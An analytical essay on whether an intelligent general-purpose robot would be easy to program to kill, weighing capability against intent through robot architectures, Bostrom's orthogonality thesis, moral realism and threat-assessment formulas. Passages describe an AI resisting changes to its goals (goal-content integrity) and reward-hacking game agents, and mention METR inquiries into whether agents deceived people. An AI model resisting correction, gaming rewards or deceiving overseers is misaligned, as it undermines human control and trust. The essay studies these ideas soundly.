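# Would an intelligent robot be easy to program to kill? Capability and intent in autonomous machines

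## Background: the claim and the parts of a robot it concerns

People often claim that a robot clever enough to be generally useful would also be easy to program to kill, because helping a person and killing one take the same abilities. The usual reply is that harm depends on the goals a machine receives and on who deploys it, not on how capable it is.

The dispute concerns general-purpose robots, which are meant to do many tasks in places designed for people, such as kitchens, shops and hospital corridors. It does not concern welding arms that repeat one movement behind a fence, or the armed robots that armies already use, which were designed as weapons. Humanoid robots for general use are only beginning to leave the laboratory. XPENG, a Chinese electric car maker, plans to begin training its humanoid IRON as an assistant in its own shops in early 2027 (XPENG, 2026).

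A robot's capability is what it can bring about with its body, senses and software, whatever anyone uses it for. Its goal is the outcome its software selects actions to reach. Intent means aiming at an outcome, and it always belongs to someone or something in particular: the maker, the user, an intruder who has broken into the software, or conceivably the machine itself. The claim is about capability and the reply is about goals and intent, so the two sides can argue at length without contradicting each other.

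### From sensing to movement

NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough* (2026) describes Agile ONE SN, a humanoid with the usual parts. Agile Robots makes it using technology from the chip designer NVIDIA. The robot is 1.40 metres tall, weighs 40 kilograms and lifts 3 kilograms with each arm. Its joints can move in 31 independent ways, called degrees of freedom. Cameras on the head and wrists, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and inertial sensors (which measure the robot's tilt and acceleration) send data to an onboard computer, which drives the motors.

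The software sits between the sensors and the motors. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the traditional design as a stack of perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera images into a description of the scene, such as a glass on a table with a person beside it. Planning picks a sequence of actions that should lead from that scene to a desired one. Control works out the joint angles and forces for each action and corrects them as the arm moves. The description of the desired scene is the robot's goal, and planning uses it to choose actions. Perception and control don't need the goal, so the routines that find and grip a glass run the same way whether the robot will hand it to a guest or throw it through a window.

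That separation gives the claim much of its plausibility, and something like it is still found in newer designs. XPENG divides its robot's software into three levels by speed. A slow system at the top interprets objectives and plans tasks, a fast one in the middle reads the surroundings and turns them into actions, and the lowest coordinates power, communication and movement and reports the state of the body to the levels above. The lowest level could limit the arm's speed or force without any information about the objective, but without that information it could not distinguish a harmful purpose from a harmless one.

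### What "programmed" can mean

In the oldest sense of programming, a programmer writes the robot's goal in code. The goal may be a list of positions for an arm to pass through, a condition that triggers a movement, or a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes so the software can pick the action with the best score. Factory arms and other single-task machines work this way, as do many robots with the traditional stack. To change the goal, someone needs access to the software and has to know what to write.

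In a robot with a language-model planner, an order in ordinary language does the job of a line of code. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fitting replies. The planner turns "bring me a drink" into a list of steps (go to the kitchen, find a bottle, grasp it, come back), and other software carries them out. Li and colleagues count SayCan among the early systems of this type. In another, Code as Policies, the language model writes a short robot program in response to the order, so there is still code, but no human wrote it. The person giving the order needs a way to communicate with the robot but no programming skill.

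An action model, also called a vision-language-action model (VLA), is a neural network trained on examples to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. RT-2, an influential early VLA, treated a robot's movements like words, so one network could learn from both the web and recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, a later model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), is open for others to use and modify. It was trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about one million demonstrations from 21 institutions on 22 kinds of robot body.

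Li and colleagues write an action model as a conditional probability,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l),$$

where $a_t$ is the movement at moment $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has sensed up to then, $l$ is the instruction and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. In the usual method, behaviour cloning, developers adjust $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right],$$

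which amounts to making the demonstrators' own movements as probable as possible. A goal can therefore enter at two points. A user changes $l$ by saying something else; changing $\theta$ takes new examples, computing power and access to the network. The second formula also has no term for whether an outcome is good or bad. It measures resemblance to the demonstrations and nothing more, so any restraint in the model has to come from the examples, from its earlier training on text and images, or from something outside it.

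A robot that could only repeat its demonstrations would be hard to turn to anything new, so it matters how far an action model can generalize beyond its examples. EngineAI (2026), a Chinese maker of humanoids, pre-trained its action model on 50,000 hours of human movement and reports a 90% success rate on combinations of instructions that were new to the model. This is the company's own figure, and new combinations are probably an easier test than wholly new tasks. EngineAI also has a robot picking and delivering materials in a factory and runs a knockout competition for fighting robots. It presents the competition as a test of balance and motion control, which factory robots also need.

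Current designs combine the three. XPENG puts a planner that works with language and images above an action model and connects them with conventional software. "Easy to program to kill" is therefore three claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. For example, if a stranger can talk a planner into something, we learn little about how hard it is to retrain an action model.

### Four conditions for killing on purpose

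Before a robot kills a person on purpose, all of the following have to hold:

1. Someone or something aims at the death.
2. The robot's software takes on a matching goal, through code, an order or training.
3. The robot is physically able to kill and is in a position to do so.
4. Nothing stops it.

Because all four must hold, the probability of a deliberate killing is a product. Write $A$ for the aim, $G$ for the matching goal, $C$ for bodily ability and position, and $N$ for the absence of anything that stops the robot:

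$$P(\text{killing}) = P(A)\,P(G \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, G)\,P(N \mid A, G, C).$$

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. But the factors are not independent. A person who means to kill will look for a robot that accepts the order, has the strength for it and lacks safeguards, so averages over all robots and all users will understate the last three factors in cases where someone means to kill.

The claim from intelligence concerns $G$ and $C$, since a robot that understands more orders and handles more objects will plausibly score higher on both. The reply mostly concerns $A$ and the part of $N$ that depends on who deploys the robot and how. Intelligence may also lower $N$, because refusal and an ethical layer both require some grasp of consequences. Refusal means that the robot declines an order because of the order's effects or purpose. An ethical layer is a software module that predicts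 the results of possible actions and blocks or enforces them by a rule.

A robot's physical ability is separate from its intelligence. I-Connect007's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns* reports a lecture in which the computer scientist Daniel Weld said, "Brains don't kill." He put the danger in the effectors, the devices and systems that an AI can operate. Agile ONE SN lifts 3 kilograms per arm, while EngineAI advertises software that keeps a robot steady under loads of more than 35 kilograms. The two differ in physical capability regardless of what their planning software can do. Lifting strength alone is a poor measure, though, because effectors include any equipment that the robot can reach and operate.

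The aim in the first condition could in principle be the machine's own. An article in Scientific American proposes a design to prevent this. The machine's only purpose would be to realise human values, which it would initially be uncertain about and would learn by observing people's choices. It would have no built-in drive to protect itself and no strong incentive to disable its off switch. The proposal fits the reply well because it seeks safety through the machine's goal without limiting its ability. A murderous user remains a separate problem, because his values are also human values.

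If a robot kills someone without aiming at the death, the killing is an accident, even if the robot did exactly what its software selected. Weld expects accidental harm and dismisses the idea that AIs will "wake up and want to kill us". In his example, a household robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible might make messes to have more to clean. If told to do whatever is necessary to keep the house from getting messy, it might lock out the cat or the owner. Nobody in these examples wishes anyone harm, but the robot's goal leaves out most of what the owner cares about.

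Fortune (2015) describes a case closer to the border between accident and intent. A home robot sent to fetch a drink sees a man and a woman struggling, infers that a crime is taking place, wrestles the man to the ground and holds him while it calls the police. The two are a married couple tussling over the car keys. The robot's software selected force against a person, so the harm was not a mechanical fault, but nobody intended to hurt an innocent man, and the owner had asked only for a drink. If the man had died, his death would still count as an accident. The case also counts against the reply in its simple form. A robot that could only carry drinks would have gone past the couple, but this one caused harm without anyone's bad intent because it could interpret a quarrel, though badly, and overpower an adult.

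### Where the question comes from

The word "robot" comes from a 1920 Czech play, translated into English as *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), about a factory that sells artificial workers by the thousand. People give the robots firearms to put down a workers' revolt, governments use them as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that they have killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on a commander's order. The factory manager's wife excuses her husband because he cannot know what buyers want the robots for. The robots' own revolt results instead from a scientist's secret change to the formula, which made a few hundred of them more human. In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), robots are built to follow Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must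 protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, finds the laws inadequate because a robot that followed the first one thoroughly might roam the world preventing harm, or obstruct its owner's plans because they carried some risk.

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines whose own decision procedure takes moral considerations into account. Mitchell Waldrop named the field in 1987, and Moor set out its best-known classification in 2006. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information itself and works out what to do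 when principles conflict; Moor puts Asimov's robots here. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as ordinary adults do. There are vicious counterparts too, such as a home computer that a virus has set to sending spam, using abilities it already had. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that only full ethical agents are agents at all. If that is right, no existing robot can aim at a death, and only a human being can meet the first condition.

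## State the argument from general intelligence and find what it depends on

The argument from general intelligence starts from what a useful robot has to be able to do:

1. A generally useful robot must find people, predict what they will do and handle objects near them.
2. These abilities serve any purpose, including harmful ones.
3. So to make the robot kill, someone need only change its goal.
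4. Changing the goal is cheap.
5. So a generally useful robot would be easy to program to kill.

The step to "need only change its goal" is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the robot's helpful abilities would be enough for killing, and so far we know only that they would be of some use. It also assumes that the robot would keep those abilities after its goal changed. The premise about cost needs separate support, since a person could accept everything before it and still think that changing a robot's goal takes a well-funded laboratory.

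### What a useful robot has to be able to do

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, describes the Coffee Test, which its proponents credit to Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. To pass, a robot must enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the coffee, recognising the machine and understanding its buttons. A robot could do this in an empty house, so general usefulness doesn't strictly require the ability to find people. In practice, buyers will want a robot that works while the family is at home, and such a robot can't keep its arm clear of a child it hasn't located. Much of the ability to find and predict people is therefore needed for safety, so removing it to make the robot less dangerous would also make accidents more likely.

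The test also helps clarify what "intelligent" has to mean here. IBM's computer Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there and go. Agar treats agency, the capacity to make plans about the world and act on them, as a matter of degree. He calls Watson a clumsy agent because it could represent a great deal of the world but do very little in it. People using computers have usually supplied the agency themselves, as they do with a hammer. A robot with an excellent language model and poor hands would be closer to Watson than to the robot in the argument.

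### The kettle

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives an example that makes the second premise hard to resist. When a robot pours boiling water from a kettle, the tilt, the flow rate and the trajectory are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Write $s$ for the state of the kitchen, $a$ for the movement and $f$ for the physics that turns them into a result:

$$r = f(s, a).$$

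$r$ is a cup of tea if $s$ has a mug under the spout, and a scald if $s$ has a hand there. Since $a$ is the same in both cases, nobody could tell them apart by examining $a$ alone, and a rule that banned the movement would also ban making tea.

Barez uses the example to argue that safety depends on context for a robot, whereas a chatbot should withhold a bomb recipe from everyone. To avoid scalding someone by accident, a robot has to recognise a hand under the spout, and that ability also gives it the information it would need to scald someone on purpose. Better perception therefore reduces accidents without making deliberate harm any less feasible.

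Pouring hot water on a person is harder than pouring it into a mug, because a child pulls away and an adult can grab the kettle. A scald is also usually not fatal. To kill a healthy adult who resists, a robot would need speed, strength or equipment that it doesn't need to make tea. The gap is much smaller with infants and bedridden patients, whom developers of care robots have in mind. Whether a robot's helpful abilities are enough for killing therefore depends on its body and on who is near it.

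### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

People who make the argument often support it with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." That is, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

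A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed goals, nearly every point would stand for a possible agent. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The thesis is fairly hard to deny on that definition, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal.

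Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. Neither reservation matters much for robots. A more important one, in a footnote, is that the thesis is about what is logically possible. Bostrom doesn't infer that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent (one far more intelligent than any human) an arbitrary goal. The thesis therefore supports the premise that abilities can serve any purpose, but not the premise that changing the goal is easy.

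*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for defending the orthogonality thesis as a theoretical possibility and then using it as if it made hostile AI likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a modest version of the thesis, in which great capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

Bostrom's paper even gives a reason to doubt that changing a robot's goal would be easy. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from altering them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. A robot whose final goal was the welfare of its household would have a reason to resist an intruder if it understood what the intruder was doing to its software. By this reasoning, a very intelligent robot with settled goals would be harder to repurpose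 than a simple one. It would also resist its owner's corrections, so few designers would want to rely on this resistance.

Present robots probably have no such settled goals. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. He also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing. Without values, he thinks, any intelligence would be overwhelmed by the number of things it might consider, which AI researchers call the frame problem.

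Heylighen's two claims have opposite implications for a robot with a language-model planner. Absorbed values might make the planner less likely to follow a murderous order. But a system that takes all its goals from prompts has no goals of its own to preserve, so its current goal is easy to change. The frame problem also doesn't show that the values must be kind, since even a murderer has to know what matters in a situation.

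There is also practical evidence for the thesis. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that its developers specify. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, provided that rewards aren't too rare. Some systems trained on video games became skilled at collecting rewards through pointless behaviour, such as moving in circles indefinitely, instead of playing as intended.

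Dung cautions that it remains open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever its reward function. If only some reward functions allow this, broad ability limits which goals a system can have. Dung also cautions that the reasoning might not extend to supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce examples, as action models do in behaviour cloning. The evidence from reinforcement learning is therefore weaker for a robot with an action model, and it isn't obvious that such a robot has a final goal in Bostrom's sense.

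### Landmines and what intelligence adds

Landmines kill without any intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts the civilian share at 84%. The total includes casualties from munitions that failed to explode when fired or dropped, but many came from devices triggered by their victims. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026) attributes 1,530 casualties to improvised mines set off by pressure or a tripwire, more than to any other type of device.

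So a weapon doesn't need intelligence to kill. A mine doesn't choose its victim, and specialists therefore disagree about whether it counts as an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because the victim, not the user, triggers the strike. An article in War on the Rocks objects that a tripwire mine is only ever off or on and doesn't select anything.

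A more advanced autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as the shape of a military vehicle or the way a person moves. A mine's profile, if it has one, is little more than enough pressure or a tug on a wire. ICRC (2026) warns that even with the more advanced weapon, the user can't know in advance exactly who or what it will strike.

Intelligence makes a machine more selective about whom it attacks and useful for more tasks. A general-purpose robot could in principle look for one particular person, follow that person into another room, and do household chores such as laundry at other times. Selectivity can also spare people. Civilians suffer so much from mines partly because a mine can't distinguish a farmer from a soldier.

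The comparison with mines is limited as an objection to the argument, because people make mines to kill and nobody has to repurpose them. It refutes the idea that intelligence is what makes a machine deadly, but leaves open whether intelligence makes a peaceful machine easier to redirect. It does narrow the worry, because someone who doesn't care who dies gains little from a robot that can make coffee, while someone who wants a particular person dead might gain a lot.

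### Would a sufficiently intelligent machine decline?

Perhaps an intelligent enough machine would understand that killing is wrong and wouldn't do it, no matter how people programmed it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a similar unspoken assumption, that better performance brings better morals.

The philosophical version begins with moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong independently of what anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones. If both are real in the same sense, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems will arrive at the same values. On this view, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. If murder is objectively wrong, no one could use such a robot to commit murder, and the premise that changing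 the goal is easy would be false.

Moral realism alone doesn't support that conclusion. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says that moral cognitivism and moral internalism must also hold. By his definitions, moral cognitivism means that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what the true morality is, and moral internalism means that any such agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act on it. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds.

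In a 2020 survey that Dung reports, about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of moral claims, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both ($0.65 \times 0.41 \approx 0.27$). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. The survey suggests that a designer shouldn't count on the Tall Order, although a poll of philosophers doesn't give the probability that a robot will behave.

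The usual reply is that an agent can know what is right without being motivated to do it. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate action without some desire. Bostrom's argument can draw on Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate action, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be built so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

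Dung's version of the reply uses amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well and don't care about it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Someone can be clever and indifferent to morality even if strict internalists are right that a genuine moral judgement always motivates. Internalism would only imply that what such a person thinks about right and wrong doesn't count as a genuine moral judgement. Similarly, a machine could tell its owner that killing is wrong and then kill him, whether or not it had made a sincere moral judgement.

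Another argument that intelligence leads to decency avoids metaethics. Dung discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that people learn sensitivity to moral features and to ordinary facts together, each depending on the other. If machines learned this way, a designer or an intruder couldn't easily remove the moral sensitivity without damaging general problem-solving. The step from shared abilities to "need only change its goal" would then fail, because the abilities wouldn't survive the change. Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals and is compatible with a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. This defends the thesis but doesn't show that Railton is wrong about how machines will in fact develop, which is the more useful question for someone assessing a robot.

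*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to study robot behaviour, reports data from existing models that appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems that approach general intelligence seem to acquire common sense with it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model whether it would consider infecting everyone alive with tumours to speed up cancer research. The model immediately declined and gave moral reasons. The paper cautions against assuming without argument that a superintelligent agent would have only a primitive grasp of morality.

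Results like these can't refute a thesis about what is possible, but they are evidence about what is likely. They are most reassuring about cases where a well-meaning user phrases a request carelessly. A murderer means what he orders, and researchers would need to test whether more capable models refuse such orders more often.

Even the full Tall Order might not protect everyone. Häggström points out that objective morality could favour human extinction, for example if it required as much pleasure as possible and human brains were an inefficient way to produce it. Many people also think it right to kill an attacker to save a victim, so a robot with perfect morals might kill too.

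The realist's hope also concerns very intelligent machines, whereas the argument depends only on a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and avoid the people in it. A robot could do that long before it could discover moral truths.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) claim that the best-known argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading. But the first is about general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it, while the second is about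 instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without examining the goal.

Müller and Cannon's example is a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the standard story, it can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To reach these conclusions, it must reason about much more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. A program that can reason broadly enough to be dangerous should also be able to question its goal.

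Häggström replies that the machine can consider the thought but has no reason to accept it. To decide whether to change its goal, a machine needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to preserving ecosystems would judge which goal led to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its current one. He admits that this argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the Tall Order, if true, would rule out.

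The robot argument doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the commander of an army, who keeps redefining the problem. A household robot needs a little of the commander's ability, because a robot told to fill a cup has to stop pouring if a child reaches across the table. The rest of its work needs only the foot soldier's kind of intelligence, which is enough to carry out an order to kill. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people designed it or used it badly.

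Their charge does count against a looser claim that often accompanies the argument, that the more intelligent a robot is, the easier it will be to turn to killing. They suggest there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals. Towards the instrumental end, a more intelligent robot carries out its orders better. Further along, it might also consider what the orders are for. Whether it would then refuse depends on what it cares about, which its intelligence doesn't determine.

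### What is left in dispute

Both sides agree that capability isn't enough. In *Evil Robots*, Rowe quotes the computer scientist Graeme Hirst as saying, "Computers can be evil if programmed that way." He adds that there are people behind the harmful programs. One of his examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that crippled Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, apparently with American and Israeli support. Someone who fears intelligent robots can agree with all of this, because their worry is that robots will be programmed that way. Stuxnet also doesn't tell us much about what a single user could do, since few users have government support.

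Agar draws a distinction about superintelligence that fits robots too. It is one thing to say that a machine will probably form the goal of killing us, and another to say that if it formed that goal, we could do little to stop it. He thinks that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the conditional statement. Likewise, the shared abilities in the kettle example support a conditional: if a robot takes on a murderous goal, and its body is up to it, much of the necessary skill is already there. They don't make it likely that anyone will supply the goal, or that the robot's software will accept it. (Accidental killing, as a by-product of some other goal, is a different matter.)

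What remains is a disagreement about cost. Let $R$ be everything that it costs someone to make an existing robot kill, including the cost of getting access to it, changing its goal, adding any equipment it lacks, overcoming whatever would stop it, and the risk of being caught. Let $K$ be the cost of the cheapest other way to bring about the same death. The robot makes the killing easier only if

$$R < K.$$

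$K$ is already low for indiscriminate killing, as mines show. It may be much higher for killing one particular person, so the robot's ability to select a target could matter. People who find the argument convincing tend to assume that $R$ is little more than the work of giving the robot a new instruction, while their critics also count everything else involved.

Greater intelligence may reduce some of these requirements and increase others. $R$ also depends on who is trying, since an intruder has to break in to get the access an owner already has.

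## Say whose intent is meant

Security analysts have a rule for combining what somebody can do with what that person wants. In the defence sector it usually runs "threat equals capability times intent". Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, whose version concerned how threatening a rival appears:

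$$\text{threat perception} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}.$$

Because capability and intent are multiplied, the perceived threat disappears if either falls to zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat went away because intent changed instead, when the Soviet Union fell.

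The rule looks made for the dispute about robots, since the claim from intelligence concerns the first factor and the reply concerns the second. But a rival state both owns its weapons and decides what to do with them. With a robot, the capability is in the machine, while the intent may belong to the maker, the user, an intruder or conceivably the machine itself. These four also differ in what they can get the robot to do, so it makes more sense to estimate the threat separately for each holder of intent, $h$:

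$$T_h = C_h \times I_h.$$

$C_h$ is the harm that $h$ could cause with the robot, and $I_h$ is how likely $h$ is to intend harm. A company that can send new software to every robot it has sold has a very large $C_h$ and, hopefully, a tiny $I_h$. A resentful relative in the same house may have a small $C_h$ and a large $I_h$. A robot's clean record with its first owner is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe with its second.

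Capability is usually easier to estimate than intent. CIA's *Notes in National Intelligence* counts the "doctrine of enemy capabilities" among the most useful things military intelligence has to offer. A capability in this sense is a course of action within the capacity of "the person or thing concerned", regardless of intent. An assessor could list a robot's capabilities in the same way and prepare for all of them, but would still not know which robots to worry about, because every robot that can pour from a kettle would be listed as able to scald someone.

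METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, divides the question differently. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts evidence into means (what harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). Opportunity is an addition to Singer's formula, which does not include safeguards. METR also defines motive by what an agent might attempt, so evaluators can test for it without first settling what, if anything, the agent feels.

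### The maker, the user and the intruder

Evidence of a maker's intent mostly dates from before the robot reaches its first customer. It includes specifications, the choice of training demonstrations, test results and sales contracts. The clearest evidence would be a component or trained skill with no peaceful use, but most have one. EngineAI's fighting robots, for example, practise the same balance that factory robots need. An investigator also has to separate intent from negligence. If a company sold a robot after its own tests showed it striking people, that would show indifference to injury but not necessarily a wish for it.

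A user's intent shows in the order and the circumstances around it. "Kill him" is plain, but a murderer could describe a harmful task as an errand, and the robot's movements may look the same either way. Investigators would then have to look beyond the robot, for earlier threats, a motive such as an inheritance, or equipment the user had recently bought for it. The robot's records can still help. If they show that it reported a person in the way and the user repeated the order, an accident becomes much harder to claim. A robot that reports foreseeable harm and stores the answer will therefore produce better evidence than one that silently stops or carries on.

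If an intruder is suspected, the investigator must first show that someone broke in. Signs of a break-in include software that differs from the maker's release and commands from an account the owner wasn't using. A break-in alone doesn't prove intent to kill, since the intruder may have wanted camera footage or a ransom. It would be stronger evidence of that intent if the intruder had waited for a particular person to enter the room. An owner can falsely blame an intruder, and an intruder can use the owner's account, so the records need to be kept where neither can alter them.

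*Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015) discusses several damaging computer worms, including the "I Love You" worm of 2000 and Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme. It observes that the programs needed no hostile intent or emotion, and that simple goals from human beings were enough to affect economies and defence departments. In such cases, asking what the machine intended adds nothing to asking what its programmers intended. The machine's intent becomes a separate question when the software selects means that its programmers didn't foresee.

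### The machine's own intent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to talk about a machine's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could adopt any of three strategies, which Dennett calls stances:

- The physical stance uses the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. It would work in principle, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. In practice people use it mainly for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer full of flood water won't run.
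- The design stance assumes that each part does its job. A player who knew the program could follow its instructions and arrive at the move.
- The intentional stance ascribes information and goals to the machine and works out what would be the most rational thing to do, given both.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent could predict them better by working out the best move and expecting the computer to make it. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict in this way. The definition doesn't require that the system really has beliefs and desires. Someone who dislikes those words can speak of stored information and goal specifications instead and make the same predictions. The same person can also treat the computer as an opponent during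 the game and as a collection of circuits while repairing it.

An assessor of robots will probably need all three stances. The physical stance can predict whether a worn brake in the shoulder joint will hold, and the design stance can predict whether a speed limiter will act when a person comes within reach. But suppose the owner has told the robot to keep the hallway clear, and somebody is asleep there. If the planner is a large neural network, the best available prediction may come from asking what would achieve the goal, given what the robot has detected. This works only if the system is good at pursuing its goal. A poorly trained action model might do something that makes no sense for any goal.

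Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, and to say that it closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter test. He considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. A physiological account probably wouldn't reveal anything these behaviours have in common, but the goal of getting food does. By this test, attributing a goal to a thermostat adds very little, because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

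Bennett's test also suggests what evidence would show that a robot was aiming at harm. A single blow proves little, because a fault could cause it. Suppose evaluators ran the robot in simulation with different obstacles. If it reached the same simulated person by the stairs when the lift was out of order and through the garden when the front door was locked, a goal would explain the pattern far better than a series of unrelated faults. Investigators can't rerun a real incident so freely, so they need other evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such inquiries to cover, including how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it took active steps to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A language model's written reasoning is useful here but not conclusive,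 since it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

A sceptic will object that a robot only executes its program, and that talk of its goals is shorthand for the goals of the people who made or instructed it. On this view, "the robot meant to kill him" is not literally true, just as a missile does not literally want to find a tank. Ada Lovelace took roughly this view in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The philosopher John Searle later argued that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding what they mean.

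Dennett's best-known discussion of machine guilt is an essay about HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills four of the crew in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It first appeared as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), and the MIT Press republished it online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). In it, Dennett answers the claim that machines only execute instructions with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won the first game of its 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue took a stray pawn, a move that one of its designers would never have dared to consider. Dennett credits Deep Blue with the win because the designers didn't find the winning moves.

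The sceptic can accept all of this. Deep Blue did execute its program at every step, but knowing that didn't help anyone predict the pawn capture. The point about authorship is even weaker for an action model, because training set its parameters and nobody wrote out the steps. The claim that a machine "only executes" is therefore compatible with everything an evaluator needs from the intentional stance. The sceptic does have a strong case on guilt.

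English and American law require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, for murder. Dennett quotes a definition in which this can be a purpose, a belief or negligence. It doesn't require emotion, so *Star Trek*'s unemotional Spock could be guilty. Many computer programs already have something resembling purposes and beliefs, but Dennett thinks that moral responsibility also requires higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. A system must be able to examine and criticise its own policies, which Deep Blue couldn't do. It also needs to know enough about the world to have some understanding of the human condition.

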